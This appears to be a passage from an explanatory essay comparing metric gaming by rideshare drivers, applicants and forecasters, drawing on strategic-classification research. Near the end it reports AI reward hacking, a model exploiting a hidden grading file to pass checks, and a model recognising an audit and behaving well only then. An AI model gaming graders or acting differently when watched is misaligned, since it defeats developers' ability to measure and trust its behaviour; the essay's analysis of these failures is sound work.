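| Who optimizes | Drivers | The person who wants to be accepted | The forecaster, while others respond | The training process, and sometimes the model itself |
| What goes wrong | The count of drivers is false | The person's features no longer mean what they did | The forecast changes the outcome | The score no longer reflects the task |
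| Is coordination necessary? | Usually, except in small groups | No | No | No |
| How soon does the failure show? | Within minutes, as a surge | When accepted people turn out to be unsuitable, perhaps years later | When results come in | Sometimes only after release |
| Does it reverse? | Yes, when drivers log back on | Rarely, since the books stay in the attic | It may settle or keep alternating | Not without more training |
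| Who is harmed? | Riders, and sometimes drivers | The decision-maker and honest applicants | Anyone who relies on the forecast | Users and developers |

Gaming a price pays quickly. Parents who buy books to get a child into a school may wait years for the place, while an airport driver who gives up two minutes can have a higher-paying passenger a few minutes later. Gaming a price is also harder to undo. A school can expel a student whose application turns out to be false, but a platform would have to take back money from many drivers and refund many riders, with little evidence left of the shortage.

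The result also depends on what other people do. In *Decline Now*, Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) model the DoorDash campaign in which drivers refused low-paying orders. They find that collective action works less well when there are more workers than the platform needs. They suggest that this helps explain how platforms behave, since a group that refuses work does less harm to a company with plenty of spare drivers.

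Strategic classification usually assumes that everyone is rational and responds to the rule in the same way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that models with this assumption predict sudden jumps in behavior that real populations often don't show. If even a small share of people don't act strategically, the stable rules that the theory predicts can disappear. An airport lot contains some drivers who follow the plan, some who cheat on it and some who never heard about it, so a designer should test a pricing rule against a mix of all three.

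Finally, the airport drivers gain only if the platform adjusts its price in response to the false shortage, whereas parents who buy books would prefer the school never to change its rule. Buyers who refuse a fair price so that a learning seller will lower it also depend on an adjustment. The better a surge rule responds to real shortages, the more drivers can earn from a false one. For example, doubling the maximum surge from $20 to $40 would give riders and drivers a stronger signal after a concert, but it would also double the surge from any given log-off.

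### Which remedies carry over

**Costly signals.** In strategic classification, people stop gaming a feature when changing it costs more than acceptance is worth. For the same reason, a scooter's battery charge is a better signal than one that anyone can change with a tap. But a group can gain much more from gaming than one person can. In the earlier example of ten drivers at a train station, a driver who logs off alone earns nothing instead of $8, so the platform doesn't need a penalty to stop one driver. If all ten log off, each expects $13.38, so logging off would have to cost each of them more than $5.38 to remove the gain. A driver who logs off to eat would also pay that cost. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such costs to honest people "social burden", and report that rules designed for perfectly rational agents tend to maximize it.

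Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, use drivers' mass log-offs to show that the people being judged can move first. They prove that the order depends on how quickly the decision-maker updates its rule relative to how quickly those people adapt. If the decision-maker is much faster, the people lead, choosing their actions in anticipation of its response. If it is much slower, they follow, adapting to a rule that stays in place.

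A platform with surge pricing has both a formula and a price. The formula may stay the same for months, and drivers adapt to it. The price changes every few minutes, and here drivers act first and the price responds. Changing the price more slowly helps when it depends on a long record, as Citi Bike's rewards now partly do. If it still depends on a single count, holding it for longer makes gaming worse, as explained earlier.

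Zrnic and colleagues also find cases in which both sides do better when the agents lead. Their example is a common statistical classifier whose agents only want a higher score. The example includes no group like the riders, who pay for an induced shortage without taking part in the game.

**Hidden rules.** Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy isn't a reliable defense, because rules leak and people can work them out from past decisions. Secrecy is even weaker for prices, because a surge price that updates every two minutes gives drivers 720 prices a day to learn from, while a school applicant may see one decision a year. A platform could instead reveal part of its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies a decision-maker that names several possible rules, one of which is real. Choosing the best set to name is NP-hard if people's prior beliefs can take any form. Hiding the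 grader from an AI model can also fail. Højmark and colleagues report a case in which a model found a hidden grading file and added an irrelevant pattern to its code because the file checked for it.

**Audits** carry over better to AI models, but a model may recognize an audit and behave well only while it lasts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the user and the grader as a test and sided with the user. The model's developer then can't tell how it will behave when nobody is grading it.

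Drivers may also notice an audit, such as the earlier test in which the platform keeps counting them for ten minutes after they log off. But the platform can make that change permanent, whereas an AI developer can't grade everything a model does after release. Even if drivers then stay online only because logging off no longer pays, they are still available to take riders.
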